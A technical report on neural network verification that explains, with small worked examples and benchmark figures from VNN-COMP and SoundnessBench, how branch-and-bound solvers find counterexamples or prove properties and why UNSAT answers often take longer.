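The comparison with plain branch and bound is the fairest, because Oliva uses the same relaxation and the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split, and differs only in the order in which it explores subproblems. Oliva was up to 25 times faster on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10, but the median speedup was about 2.2 overall and barely above 1 on MNIST. On one MNIST problem, the greedy ordering took about 50 times as long as the plain one. The comparison with α,β-CROWN may be less fair, because that solver is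 built for graphics processors and the paper lists only an eight-core CPU.

Oliva's gains come from SAT problems, which have a counterexample. Where both Oliva and the plain version found one, the greedy ordering had a median speedup of about 2.5 times on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 times on the deep one. On UNSAT problems, which have no counterexample, both of Oliva's orderings took about as long as the plain version. The 80-fold speedups probably occurred on problems where the plain version ran out of time, since the separate SAT and UNSAT comparisons exclude those problems.

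### Why reordering doesn't help with UNSAT

In plain branch and bound, whether a case needs splitting depends on the case, not on when the solver reaches it. So with the relaxation and splitting rule fixed, an UNSAT query always produces the same tree of cases, and the solver has to settle all of them, whatever order it takes them in.

To shorten an UNSAT run, a solver needs tighter relaxations or better splits, which reduce the number of cases. Some solvers can also reuse work. NeuralSAT, for example, learns from contradictions, so a contradiction in one case may rule out others it has not yet visited. The order in which such a solver visits cases could therefore affect UNSAT runs too.

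A timeout is poor evidence that a property holds. On the base CIFAR-10 network, Oliva solved more than 110 problems beyond the 42 that the plain version solved. Since reordering does not help with UNSAT, nearly all of the extra answers were presumably SAT, which means the plain version had timed out on problems that had counterexamples. Not all of these counterexamples were easy to find with an attack, because NeuralSAT began with a random attack in these experiments and still solved only 70 problems on that network.

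### Counterexamples that attacks miss

Ordinary benchmarks can't show how often all methods miss a counterexample, because if no tool finds one, nobody knows that the query was SAT. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by planting counterexamples. Its main aim is to catch verifiers that wrongly report UNSAT. The planted counterexamples had to be hard for an attack to find, because a verifier that finds one at the start never attempts a proof.

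The researchers chose a random point near the edge of each box of allowed inputs and trained the network with two conflicting goals. The network had to misclassify the chosen point, but only by a small margin, because a large one would have made the point easier to find. It also had to correctly classify any inputs that the PGD attack found during training. Fixing one of these inputs tended to undo an earlier fix, so they trained on the attack's results from the last 300 rounds together.

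This produced 260 planted counterexamples in 26 small networks. Zhou and colleagues then searched for each one with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks. They discarded the 54 that either method found and kept the other 206.

The hidden counterexamples lie in tiny regions. On one network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, the nearest correctly classified point was on average 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube that extends this far in each direction fills about one part in 10^82 of the allowed box. The real regions may be larger in some directions, but random sampling still has almost no chance of finding them. The training has also removed most of the slopes that would lead PGD towards them.

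Verifiers did little better within 100 seconds per query. Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and two versions of Marabou, and most of the counterexamples were found by none of them. Some of the tools wrongly reported UNSAT. On a network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported all nine properties as proved when they split on ReLUs. The cause was a bug in a library that both use, which miscalculated the bounds for some average-pooling layers (which replace each patch of values with its mean). The library's developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly reported UNSAT on 19 of 20 queries about two small vision transformers, for reasons still unknown.

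VNN-COMP 2026 included a new version of the benchmark with 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. SuperSimple, which relies on PGD alone, found none. These counts do not show whether the successful tools used a stronger attack or found the counterexamples during the complete search. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and knew how the counterexamples had been hidden, so Vibecheck's result may be more informative than α,β-CROWN's.

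The 15 queries that α,β-CROWN did not falsify may or may not have counterexamples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that every query in that year's version was SAT, meaning it had a counterexample, but the 2026 description mentions only "some specifications" with hidden counterexamples.

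## How do solvers prove that no counterexample exists?

If an attack finds no counterexample, the solver needs a proof that covers every allowed input at once. For the two-ReLU network and the query y ≥ 2.5, the solver calculates an upper limit on y over the whole input square. This limit may be higher than the true maximum but never lower. If the limit is below 2.5, the query is UNSAT. Otherwise, the solver splits the query into cases and calculates a tighter limit for each.

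### Interval bounds

The cheapest limit comes from intervals. The solver starts with the range of each input and works out the range of every neuron, layer by layer. To get the largest value of a weighted sum, it takes the top of each range with a positive weight and the bottom of each range with a negative weight. A ReLU replaces a negative end of its range with zero. For the small network this gives

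```
x1, x2   between −1 and 1
z1, z2   between −2 and 2
h1, h2   between  0 and 2
y        between  0 and 4
```

Since 4 is above 2.5, this bound doesn't settle the query. No input actually produces an output of 4, because that would require z1 = z2 = 2, and z1 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1) while z2 reaches it only at (1, −1). Intervals miss this because they treat the neurons of a layer as if each could have its own input. The error tends to grow with every layer, so in deep networks intervals are often useless unless the input set is very small.

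### The triangle relaxation

Linear constraints can preserve the connection to the inputs, but a ReLU isn't linear. How much this matters depends on the bounds l and u on the ReLU's input z. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active and h = z. If u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and h = 0. Either way the solver loses nothing. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is unstable, and its graph is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners:

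```
h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)
```

Linear inequalities always describe convex regions, so no others that involve only z and h can do better.

Both ReLUs of the small network have l = −2 and u = 2, so the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for the two ReLUs gives

```
y = h1 + h2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3
```

The input x2 cancels out, which intervals could not represent. This lowers the limit from 4 to 3, but the query is still undecided.

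The gap between the top side of the triangle and the true ReLU is largest at z = 0, where it equals −u·l/(u − l). With bounds of −2 and 2, the gap is 1. With looser bounds of −10 and 10, the gap would be 5 and the limit on y would be 11. The relaxation is therefore tighter when the solver already has tighter bounds on the hidden neurons.

### Bound propagation

A linear programming solver can find the best limit that the triangles allow. However, a large network has tens of thousands of neurons to bound, and a proof can involve thousands of cases, so this is usually too slow. CROWN and its successors, a family of bound propagation methods, give up some precision for speed. They replace the two lower sides of each triangle with a single line h ≥ α·z, where α is between 0 and 1. Each unstable ReLU then has one line below it and one above it, and the solver can get a limit by substitution, working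 backwards from the output:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's values.
2. For an upper limit, replace each ReLU's output with its upper line if the weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
3. Write each ReLU's input as a weighted sum of the layer before, and repeat until only the network's inputs are left.
4. Calculate the largest value of the resulting expression over the input box.

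*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives a closed formula for the last step. Over a box with centre x̂ and half-width ε, the largest value of A·x + c is A·x̂ + |A|·ε + c. In the small network, the substitution ends at y ≤ x1 + 2, and the formula gives 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, as before. Here, α affects only the lower limit, −2α, which is 0 (the true minimum) when α = 0 and −2 when α = 1. A version called α-CROWN tunes these slopes by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights.

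All of this is matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound many neurons and many cases in one batch, but memory can then become the bottleneck. In their tool paper, *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer switched to less precise bounds that took much less memory for networks with many outputs. With a limit of 500 seconds per query, the number of proofs rose from 98 to 122 on CIFAR-100 and from 102 to 139 on Tiny ImageNet, another image benchmark. The number of counterexamples stayed at 31 and 43, respectively. The looser bounds presumably helped because the solver could calculate more of them.

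To draw the lines for a layer, the solver first needs that layer's bounds l and u, which it gets by running the same backward substitution from each hidden neuron. Zhou and colleagues report that existing implementations do this only once, at the start, because hidden neurons usually outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude. After a split, these implementations improve only the final limit, so the triangles elsewhere in the network stay as wide as before.

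### The proof tree for y ≥ 2.5

With both ReLUs unstable, the limit is 3. The solver now splits on the first ReLU. If it is inactive, h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. This case is closed. If it is active, h1 = z1 and only the second ReLU still needs a relaxation:

```
y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3
```

The limit of 3 occurs at (1, 1), where the real output is 2. The split hasn't helped on this side, so the solver also splits on the second ReLU. If that ReLU is active, y = 2·x1, and otherwise y = x1 + x2, both of which are at most 2.

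```
no ReLU fixed                  limit 3   open
├─ first inactive              limit 2   closed
└─ first active                limit 3   open
   ├─ second active            limit 2   closed
   └─ second inactive          limit 2   closed
```

The proof has five nodes, three of them leaves, and is incomplete until the solver closes every leaf. By contrast, one run of the network at (1, 0) is enough to settle the query y ≥ 1.5.

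A solver can prove that no counterexample exists by using branch and bound. It keeps a list of open cases, computes a bound for each one, discards those whose bound rules out a violation, and splits the rest. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the solver can settle that case exactly.

To settle such a case, the solver may also need the condition that the split puts on the inputs. Suppose the network had a third neuron with input z3 = 2·x1 + x2. Over the whole square, z3 reaches 3. When the first ReLU is inactive, x1 + x2 ≤ 0, so subtracting this sum from z3 cannot lower the value, and z3 ≤ (2·x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2) = x1 ≤ 1. The solver can choose the multiplier on the subtracted sum, which is 1 here. β-CROWN gives each split such a multiplier and tunes it together with the slopes.

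### How large the tree gets

With k unstable ReLUs, a tree that fixes all of them on every path has 2^k leaves. Trees are often much smaller because a split can stabilise other ReLUs and because a leaf can close before every ReLU is fixed. A leaf that closes after d splits covers up to 2^(k − d) activation patterns, as the "first inactive" leaf covered two.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give an example of a split that does this. Their network has two inputs, x1 between −1 and 1 and x2 between −2 and 2, and the query is whether x5 can be positive:

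```
x3 = ReLU(−0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1)
x4 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
x5 = −x3 + x4 − 1
```

Both ReLUs are unstable, and the initial upper bound on x5 is 1. If x4's ReLU is inactive, x5 is at most −1. If it is active, x1 + x2 is more than 1, so x2 must be positive. The other ReLU's input is then at least 0.5, so that ReLU is active and the solver doesn't need to split on it. In this case, x5 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The tree therefore has only two leaves.

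Trees can also come close to the worst case. One example is the sum Y of the outputs of ten copies of the report's small network, each with its own two inputs. The true maximum of Y is 20, but the relaxation gives a limit of 30. The limit for a copy falls from 3 to 2 only when that copy has reached one of the three leaves in the tree above. Splitting one copy is enough to rule out Y ≥ 29.5, because it lowers the total limit to 29, and this proof has three leaves. Ruling out Y ≥ 20.5 requires lowering the limits of all ten copies, so the tree needs a leaf for every combination of the copies' leaves, 3^10 = 59,049 in total. No choice of splits can reduce this number as long as the relaxation stays the same.

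Both queries are UNSAT and concern the same network with the same 20 unstable ReLUs. They differ in how close the threshold is to the true maximum. Below that maximum, Y ≥ 19.5 is SAT, and running the network once with every x1 at 1 and every x2 at 0 shows this.

A person would prove Y ≤ 20 by bounding each copy separately, which takes ten trees of five nodes each. Plain branch and bound repeats the same small argument thousands of times because it cannot reuse a result from one branch in another. Several of the techniques below are designed to avoid this repetition.

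The choice of which ReLU to split also affects the size of the tree. NeuralSAT uses a quick, approximate bound calculation to test each undecided ReLU, then splits the one that improves the output bounds most. This test covers only one split, so the chosen ReLU may not lead to the smallest tree.

### Splitting inputs instead

A solver can also cut the input box. Cutting the range of x1 in half makes the ranges of z1 and z2 narrower, and hence the triangles smaller:

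| Range of x1 | Upper limit on y | For y ≥ 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3 | open |
| −1 to 0 | 1.33 | closed |
| 0 to 1 | 2.67 | open |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 | closed |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 | closed |

This proof also has five nodes. If the solver cuts x2 first, both halves stay open at 2.67, and cutting each of them again on x2 makes seven nodes.

Input splits are inefficient when the margin is narrow. The tree of ReLU splits gives an upper bound on y of exactly 2 in every case, so it works unchanged for the query y ≥ 2.01. Input splits leave a small error in the bound for any box where a ReLU is still unstable. For a square box of width w in the corner at (1, 1), the upper bound is 2 + w/2, so the solver has to cut the box to a width below 0.02 to rule out y ≥ 2.01.

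The number of inputs matters more, because halving each input's range once gives 32 boxes for the five inputs of ACAS Xu but 2^784 for a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit. NeuralSAT therefore splits input ranges when there are few inputs and splits ReLUs otherwise.

A solver's settings can greatly affect how many properties it settles. Duong and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025, with its competition settings and with its defaults. On ACAS Xu, it found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples with the competition settings, compared with 78 and 35 with the defaults. On the Linearize NN benchmark, it proved 59 properties with the competition settings and 40 with the defaults, and found the only counterexample both times. The competition settings changed ten parameters on average. For ACAS Xu, these presumably include input splitting, but the comparison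 does not isolate the effect of any one parameter.

### Mixed-integer linear programming

Another option is to hand the whole query to a general-purpose MILP solver. For an unstable ReLU with bounds l and u, the four inequalities of the MILP encoding are

```
h ≥ 0      h ≤ u·δ
h ≥ z      h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)
```

As before, δ is 0 for an inactive ReLU and 1 for an active one. Stable ReLUs need no binary variable, so the encoding has one per unstable ReLU.

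A MILP solver also runs branch and bound. It first lets each δ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. For a given z, h is then highest where the two upper limits are equal, at δ = (z − l)/(u − l). Substituting this into h ≤ u·δ gives h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), the top side of the triangle. So the MILP solver starts from the same limit of 3, and when it branches on δ1, it fixes the first ReLU just as a dedicated verifier does. It can usually solve each linear program to the optimum, which bound propagation may not reach. But solving each one takes much longer than bound propagation, and general-purpose MILP solvers run mostly on ordinary processors.

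MILP therefore suits small networks. NeuralSAT's developers added a step that tries MILP before the main search if the fully connected layers are small. They credit this step for the improvement on Safe NLP, a benchmark of language classifiers, where the number of proofs rose from 378 to 411 and the number of counterexamples from 640 to 648. NeuralSAT also uses small MILP problems to check whether ReLUs that look unstable are in fact always active or always inactive, because the search doesn't have to split on those that are.

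### Cutting planes

A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every solution of the original problem satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. A cut can link several ReLUs, which the triangle relaxation treats separately.

The small network shows how much one cut can do. For the query y ≥ 2.5, the case with both ReLUs active is impossible, since y = 2·x1 there. Every solution of the query would therefore have at least one inactive ReLU, which in the MILP variables is

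```
δ1 + δ2 ≤ 1
```

The solver then adds this inequality to the original relaxation, with no ReLU fixed. Because h1 ≤ 2·δ1 and h2 ≤ 2·δ2, y ≤ 2·(δ1 + δ2) ≤ 2, so no counterexample exists. The solver only had to check one of the four activation patterns, because the inequality it derived there also rules out counterexamples in the other three.

A solver can build the same kind of cut for any combination of ReLU states it has ruled out. It adds up δ for the ReLUs that are active in that combination and 1 − δ for those that are inactive, and requires the total to be at most the number of ReLUs involved minus one. Few cuts are as strong as the one above. A cut over thirty ReLUs forbids only one combination of their states, and it may not move the limit at all.

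Two extensions of CROWN add cuts to bound propagation, giving each cut a multiplier like the one for a split. GCP-CROWN takes its cuts from a MILP solver that runs alongside the main search, but MILP solvers are slow to produce useful cuts for large networks. BICCOS instead derives cuts from the cases its own search has closed. It tries to shorten them by leaving out ReLUs that weren't needed for the contradiction, because shorter cuts exclude more. Zhou and colleagues note that cuts refine the relaxation at the final layer and can't directly and efficiently improve the bounds of hidden neurons.

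### Conflict clauses

Programs that solve propositional logic have long used conflict clauses. When such a program reaches a contradiction, it identifies the decisions that caused it and records a clause that forbids that combination from then on. In a network verifier, the decisions are the states of ReLUs. A clause lets the verifier skip a case or fix a ReLU without splitting on it but, unlike a cutting plane, does not tighten the relaxation.

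A clause saves work in the rest of the same search tree only if it omits some of the decisions on the path to the closed case. A clause that lists them all rules out only that case, which an ordinary search never revisits. Suppose the small network had a third ReLU with no influence on y, and the solver split on it first. In the half where the third ReLU is active, the solver would find that the first ReLU can't be inactive. If it records the clause "the first ReLU is active", without mentioning the third, it can apply the clause in the other half and skip a case there.

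The proof of a contradiction shows which decisions can be left out of the learned clause. For y ≥ 2.5 with the first ReLU inactive, the proof adds up y ≥ 2.5, h1 ≤ 0 and h2 ≤ 2. The bound h1 ≤ 0 comes from the decision about the first ReLU. The proof uses nothing from the decision about the third ReLU, so that decision has a multiplier of zero and is left out of the clause. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) suggested using these multipliers to learn clauses, and Isac, Refaeli and colleagues implemented this in Marabou in *PICID* (2025). If the proof relies on a bound that the solver derived earlier, the procedure also collects the decisions used to prove that bound. Analysing contradictions takes time, so *DeepCDCL* (2024) does it in separate threads to avoid holding up the solvers.

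The clearest separate figures for SAT and UNSAT queries come from tests of an earlier version of Isac and colleagues' tool on 180 ACAS Xu queries. Marabou without clause learning solved 175 within the time limit, and every version with clause learning solved all 180. The averages below cover the 175 queries that all versions solved. The overall averages imply that about 45 of these were SAT and 130 UNSAT.

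| Version of Marabou | SAT, average seconds | UNSAT, average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No clause learning | 1,114 | 8,432 |
| Clause learning | 541 | 3,246 |
| with restarts | 521 | 2,927 |
| with a different split rule | 506 | 3,222 |
| with restarts and the split rule | 465 | 2,806 |
| with extra shortening of clauses | 540 | 3,540 |

Clause learning alone made SAT queries about 2.1 times faster and UNSAT queries about 2.6 times faster. Adding restarts and the split rule borrowed from logic solvers raised these speedups to 2.4 and 3.0 times. A restart abandons the current search tree and begins a new one but keeps the learned clauses. Shortening the clauses further made UNSAT queries slower, apparently because the shortening took more time than the shorter clauses saved.

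These factors are relative to a weakened baseline. Several of Marabou's usual optimisations were not yet compatible with clause learning, so the researchers left them out of both sides. When they ran the fully optimised Marabou against clause learning on a set of queries that all turned out to be UNSAT, the optimised version was fastest. Isac and colleagues suspect that its better bounds explain the result.

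In 2023, Duong and colleagues tested NeuralSAT with and without restarts on 60 hard queries about image classifiers, all of them UNSAT. Both versions learned clauses. With up to three restarts, NeuralSAT proved 58 properties within 30 minutes each, 20 more than without restarts. The median number of splits fell by 9%, even though each restart repeats some work. These results support combining restarts with clause learning, but they don't isolate the effect of the learned clauses. In the same study, α,β-CROWN proved all 60 properties without learning any clauses.

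Duong and colleagues also calculate how many activation patterns a clause rules out. In a network with 62,464 ReLUs, their clauses had 16 entries on average, and a clause of that length excludes 2^62,448 patterns. That is 1/65,536 of the total, the same share as a leaf that plain branch and bound closes after 16 splits. The number of excluded patterns grows with the network even if the clause saves no work, so counting the splits that the solver avoided would be a better measure.

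Solvers can also reuse clauses in later queries. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) does this when the new query concerns the same network and is at least as strict, meaning that its allowed inputs and violating outputs all lie within those of the old query. For example, the clause "the first ReLU is active", learned from the query y ≥ 2.5, still holds for y ≥ 2.7 or for a smaller input square. It fails for y ≥ 1.5, because the input (1, −1) gives y = 2 with the first ReLU inactive.

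A typical use is finding the largest distance ε at which a classifier is robust, which takes a series of queries about the same image. For each query, the solver can reuse clauses from any earlier one with a larger ε. Even a clause that lists the whole path is useful here, because a new query starts a new tree. Elsaleh and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.9 times over solving each query from scratch.

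### Clipping the input box

Clip-and-Verify, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses constraints that bound propagation has already produced. In the small network, the relaxation gave the bound y ≤ x1 + 2. A counterexample to the property needs y ≥ 2.5, so it must have x1 ≥ 0.5. The solver can therefore discard three quarters of the input square and search only the strip where 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1.

On this strip, z1 and z2 lie between −0.5 and 2 instead of between −2 and 2. The triangles shrink, and the new limit on y is 2.4, as in the last row of the input-splitting table. This limit is tight enough to prove that the strip contains no counterexample without any splits.

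Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. For one linear constraint, a simple formula gives the smallest box that still contains every input satisfying it, in time proportional to the number of input variables. The solver then substitutes the smaller box into the linear expressions it has stored for the hidden neurons. In one network with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for rerunning bound propagation. The stored expressions still contain the old, wider relaxations, so full propagation could give tighter bounds.

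The constraint x1 + x2 ≤ 0, which holds when the first ReLU is inactive, cuts off half of the square along a diagonal. But x1 and x2 can still each reach −1 and 1, so relaxed clipping can't shrink the box. The second method, complete clipping, uses the constraint itself to tighten each hidden neuron's bound directly, with a multiplier like the one that lowered the limit on z3 from 3 to 1. With one constraint, the solver has one multiplier to choose. The best value is always at one of a few breakpoints, and the solver can find it by sorting them. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time.

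Zhou and colleagues compared complete clipping with Gurobi, a commercial linear programming solver, which they stopped after ten iterations. A round of clipping took 0.0028 seconds and a round of Gurobi took 2.47 seconds, with similar accuracy. Across their benchmarks, the two clipping methods together cut the number of cases by up to 96%. The percentage of time saved would be somewhat smaller because each remaining case takes longer to process.

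## How much longer do UNSAT answers take, and what does a timeout mean?

In the clause-learning tests on ACAS Xu, Marabou took on average 7.6 times as long to reach an UNSAT answer as a SAT answer without clause learning, and 6 times as long with it. These figures come from one solver and one family of small networks, and they exclude queries that at least one version of the solver failed to answer, so there is no reason to expect the same ratios elsewhere.

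VNN-COMP 2026 is much larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 queries in 30 benchmarks. Its main tables report the number of answers rather than the time they took, so most of its evidence about the two verdicts is indirect. If a tool finds nearly all the counterexamples in a benchmark but few of the proofs within the same time limit, the proofs were harder for that tool.

### How the competition measures tools

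Every tool runs on rented Amazon servers of about equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics card, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a graphics card. Ten of the 13 tools used the same type of machine with a graphics card. The other three, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple, used the machine without a graphics card.

The time limit per query is 20 seconds for Safe NLP, 100 seconds for CIFAR-100 and 116 seconds for ACAS Xu. The limits average about 141 seconds over the 3,373 queries of the regular track, the main part of the competition, so a tool that ran to the limit on every query would need 132 hours.

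Every benchmark counts equally toward the final score, so one with 12 queries matters as much as Safe NLP with 1,080. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. α,β-CROWN won the regular track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points. Vibecheck, which its two developers created in two months with an AI coding assistant, came second with 2,279. The minimal baseline SuperSimple came ninth with 665.

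*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers that year. They did not bring it back in 2026, so teams have little reason to shorten an attack or a slow setup step if the answer still arrives before the timeout.

Startup time can also distort comparisons. On trivial networks, Ladner and colleagues measured a startup overhead of between 0.9 seconds (nnenum) and 10.9 seconds (ACT), with 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN. If one query takes 1 second of real work and another takes 3, adding 5.6 seconds to both shrinks the ratio of their runtimes from 3 to 1.3. The competition's listed runtimes seem to exclude this overhead, because many of PyRAT's are below 2 seconds although its overhead is 7.5 seconds.

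### UNSAT runtimes on ACAS Xu

The first 14 ACAS Xu queries on that list are all UNSAT, and seven of the tools that answered all of them had these runtimes:

| Tool | Median, seconds | Slowest, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| nnenum | 2.1 | 11.0 |
| CORA | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| Vibecheck | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| NNV | 19.6 | 98.3 |

NeuralSAT took between 11.1 and 11.5 seconds on each of these queries. Nearly all of that time looks like fixed overhead, with the proof adding almost nothing. NNV has a similar minimum of about 19 seconds. For these two tools, the median is therefore a poor measure of how hard the proofs are.

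On a later query in the list, nnenum took 77.5 seconds to return UNSAT, while PyRAT took 1.9. This 40-fold difference is much larger than the difference between Marabou's average SAT and UNSAT times, so an UNSAT runtime is hard to interpret without knowing which tool produced it.

These proofs are also easy by historical standards. The original ACAS Xu runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished, whereas α,β-CROWN now answers all 186 queries within the 116-second limit. SuperSimple, which never splits a query into cases, still proved none of the first 14, even though a good tool can finish such a proof in two seconds.

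### What an attack and bounds can settle without splitting

SuperSimple runs a gradient attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and stops. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen wrote it partly to find out how many competition queries these simple techniques can answer. Comparing its results with α,β-CROWN's gives a rough idea of which queries need case splitting. The table covers nine benchmarks and the whole regular track.

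| Benchmark | Counterexamples, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Proofs, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe NLP | 662 | 662 | 161 | 418 |
| MalBeWare | 29 | 29 | 120 | 121 |
| CORA benchmark | 126 | 127 | 21 | 25 |
| Dist Shift | 8 | 8 | 53 | 64 |
| ReluSplitter | 24 | 24 | 28 | 96 |
| Linearize NN | 1 | 1 | 14 | 59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 0 | 127 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35 | 38 | 0 | 139 |
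| Challenging Certified Training | 11 | 11 | 0 | 27 |
| Whole regular track | 1,007 | 1,182 | 544 | 1,982 |

Over the whole track, SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. The 85% figure depends heavily on Safe NLP, which supplied more than half of all the counterexamples. Without Safe NLP, SuperSimple found 66% as many counterexamples and 24% as many proofs.

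Safe NLP is probably the cleanest of these comparisons. Each query concerns a sentence and automatically altered versions of it, for example with typing errors or different wording. A language model turns each version into 30 numbers, and the query covers the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The property holds if a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs puts every point of the box in the same class. The proposers drew the 1,080 queries at random instead of picking hard ones. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all of them, so no verdicts are unknown.

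On this benchmark, the attack solved every SAT query, while SuperSimple's bounds proved 161 of the 418 UNSAT queries and left 257 unproved. The 161 seems to depend more on the queries than on the tool, since n2v also proved 161 and Agate proved 162, although both compute bounds differently from SuperSimple.

Most other tools also lag further behind the winner, α,β-CROWN, on proofs than on counterexamples. PyRAT found 92% as many counterexamples and 80% as many proofs. For n2v the shares were 88% and 32%, and for NNV 81% and 52%. These gaps are not entirely due to difficulty, because some teams did not enter every benchmark. NeuralSAT's shares were 84% and 83%, but it received 86 penalties on Safe NLP, most of them probably for SAT answers whose counterexamples failed the organisers' check. Including those answers would raise its share of counterexamples to about 92%.

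### How the choice of queries affects the comparison

On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple found every known counterexample but completed no proofs, the most lopsided score in the table. The benchmark's design explains much of this. To make the benchmark harder, its proposers removed every query that plain CROWN could prove. They kept queries with adversarial examples, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. CROWN is SuperSimple's first proof method, so the filter had already removed the proofs SuperSimple was most likely to find. Tiny ImageNet went through a similar filter.

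Without such a filter, most queries can be easy. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, ran α,β-CROWN on the first 1,000 test images of handwritten digits, leaving out those that the network misclassified. For one convolutional network trained for provable robustness, α,β-CROWN answered 918 of the remaining 929 queries, 917 of them within the first ten seconds. Someone measuring a network's robustness on ordinary images faces a similar mixture of easy and hard queries, while competition results cover mainly the hard ones.

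Other proposers filtered in other ways:

- The vision transformer benchmark (ViT) excludes queries that a CROWN-like method proves easily and also those for which a strong attack finds a counterexample. No tool found a counterexample on any of its 200 queries.
- For ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, the proposers adjusted the input range and the threshold until a simple gradient attack failed. α,β-CROWN still found six counterexamples there, while SuperSimple found none.
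- Challenging Certified Training deliberately oversamples slow queries. Kaulen, who also proposed this benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 queries and then drew 18 of his 60 from those that had timed out. That is 30% of the benchmark, compared with 5% of the original queries.

The filter on CIFAR-100 exaggerates the difference in solving time between UNSAT and SAT queries, because it removes easy UNSAT queries and keeps SAT queries that an attack can solve. Keeping only queries on which attacks failed understates the difference, because it removes the quick SAT answers.

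ACT received credit for 200 UNSAT answers on the ViT benchmark, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. With all attackable queries removed and no counterexamples found, a tool that reported UNSAT every time would get the same score. ACT's answers may all be right, but on Dist Shift, which has eight known counterexamples, it found one and received seven penalties.

The ReluSplitter benchmark comes closer to an experiment on the two verdicts. It takes existing queries and rewrites each network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. The counterexamples stay the same, but proofs should get harder because the solver has more ReLUs to relax when it computes bounds. The benchmark mixes original and rewritten networks. Seven of the nine tools that scored on it found all 24 counterexamples, but the number of proofs ranged from 9 to 96. The published counts don't separate the original networks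 from the rewritten ones, so we can't tell how much of that spread the rewriting caused.

### When UNSAT is the easier answer

On MalBeWare, a malware classification benchmark, SuperSimple proved 120 of the 121 true properties without splitting. An UNSAT answer there takes one failed attack and one or two rounds of computing bounds. It is somewhat slower than a SAT answer only because the attack comes first. A tool that computed bounds before the attack might well return UNSAT sooner than SAT.

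Some tools did much worse on SAT queries than on UNSAT ones. The totals in the table below are the numbers of counterexamples and proofs that α,β-CROWN found.

| Tool | Benchmark | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | CORA benchmark | 1 of 127 | 21 of 25 |
| CORA | Collins RUL CNN | 0 of 17 | 45 of 45 |
| CORA | MetaRoom | 0 of 6 | 90 of 93 |
| NNV | CIFAR-100 | 12 of 33 | 93 of 127 |
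| n2v | CIFAR-100 | 32 of 33 | 0 of 127 |

A score of zero may have a technical cause. Eight other tools found all 17 counterexamples on Collins RUL CNN, a benchmark about predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, so they are very unlikely to be hard to find.

The last two rows, for NNV and its successor n2v, are more informative. NNV looks for counterexamples by sampling, which has little chance of success on images with 3,072 input values. On the same 200 queries, n2v used a gradient attack instead and found nearly all the counterexamples, but none of its proofs succeeded. UNSAT was therefore the harder verdict for n2v, whereas NNV had more trouble with SAT.

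Gradient attacks can be less effective on networks that use step functions, because the gradient of a step function is zero almost everywhere. One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers with a step function in place of ReLU. With a limit of 480 seconds per query, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck found 22 and PyRAT found one. No tool proved any property, so UNSAT may be even harder on this benchmark, if any of the remaining nine queries are UNSAT.

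In his doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Automated Machine Learning for Neural Network Verification*, König (2025) compared eight verifiers from an older generation on 79 image classifiers. To separate proving properties from finding counterexamples, he repeated the analysis counting only UNSAT answers as solved, because several of the tools search for counterexamples mainly as a chance to stop early. The number of solved queries dropped, most noticeably on CIFAR-10, where most queries were SAT.

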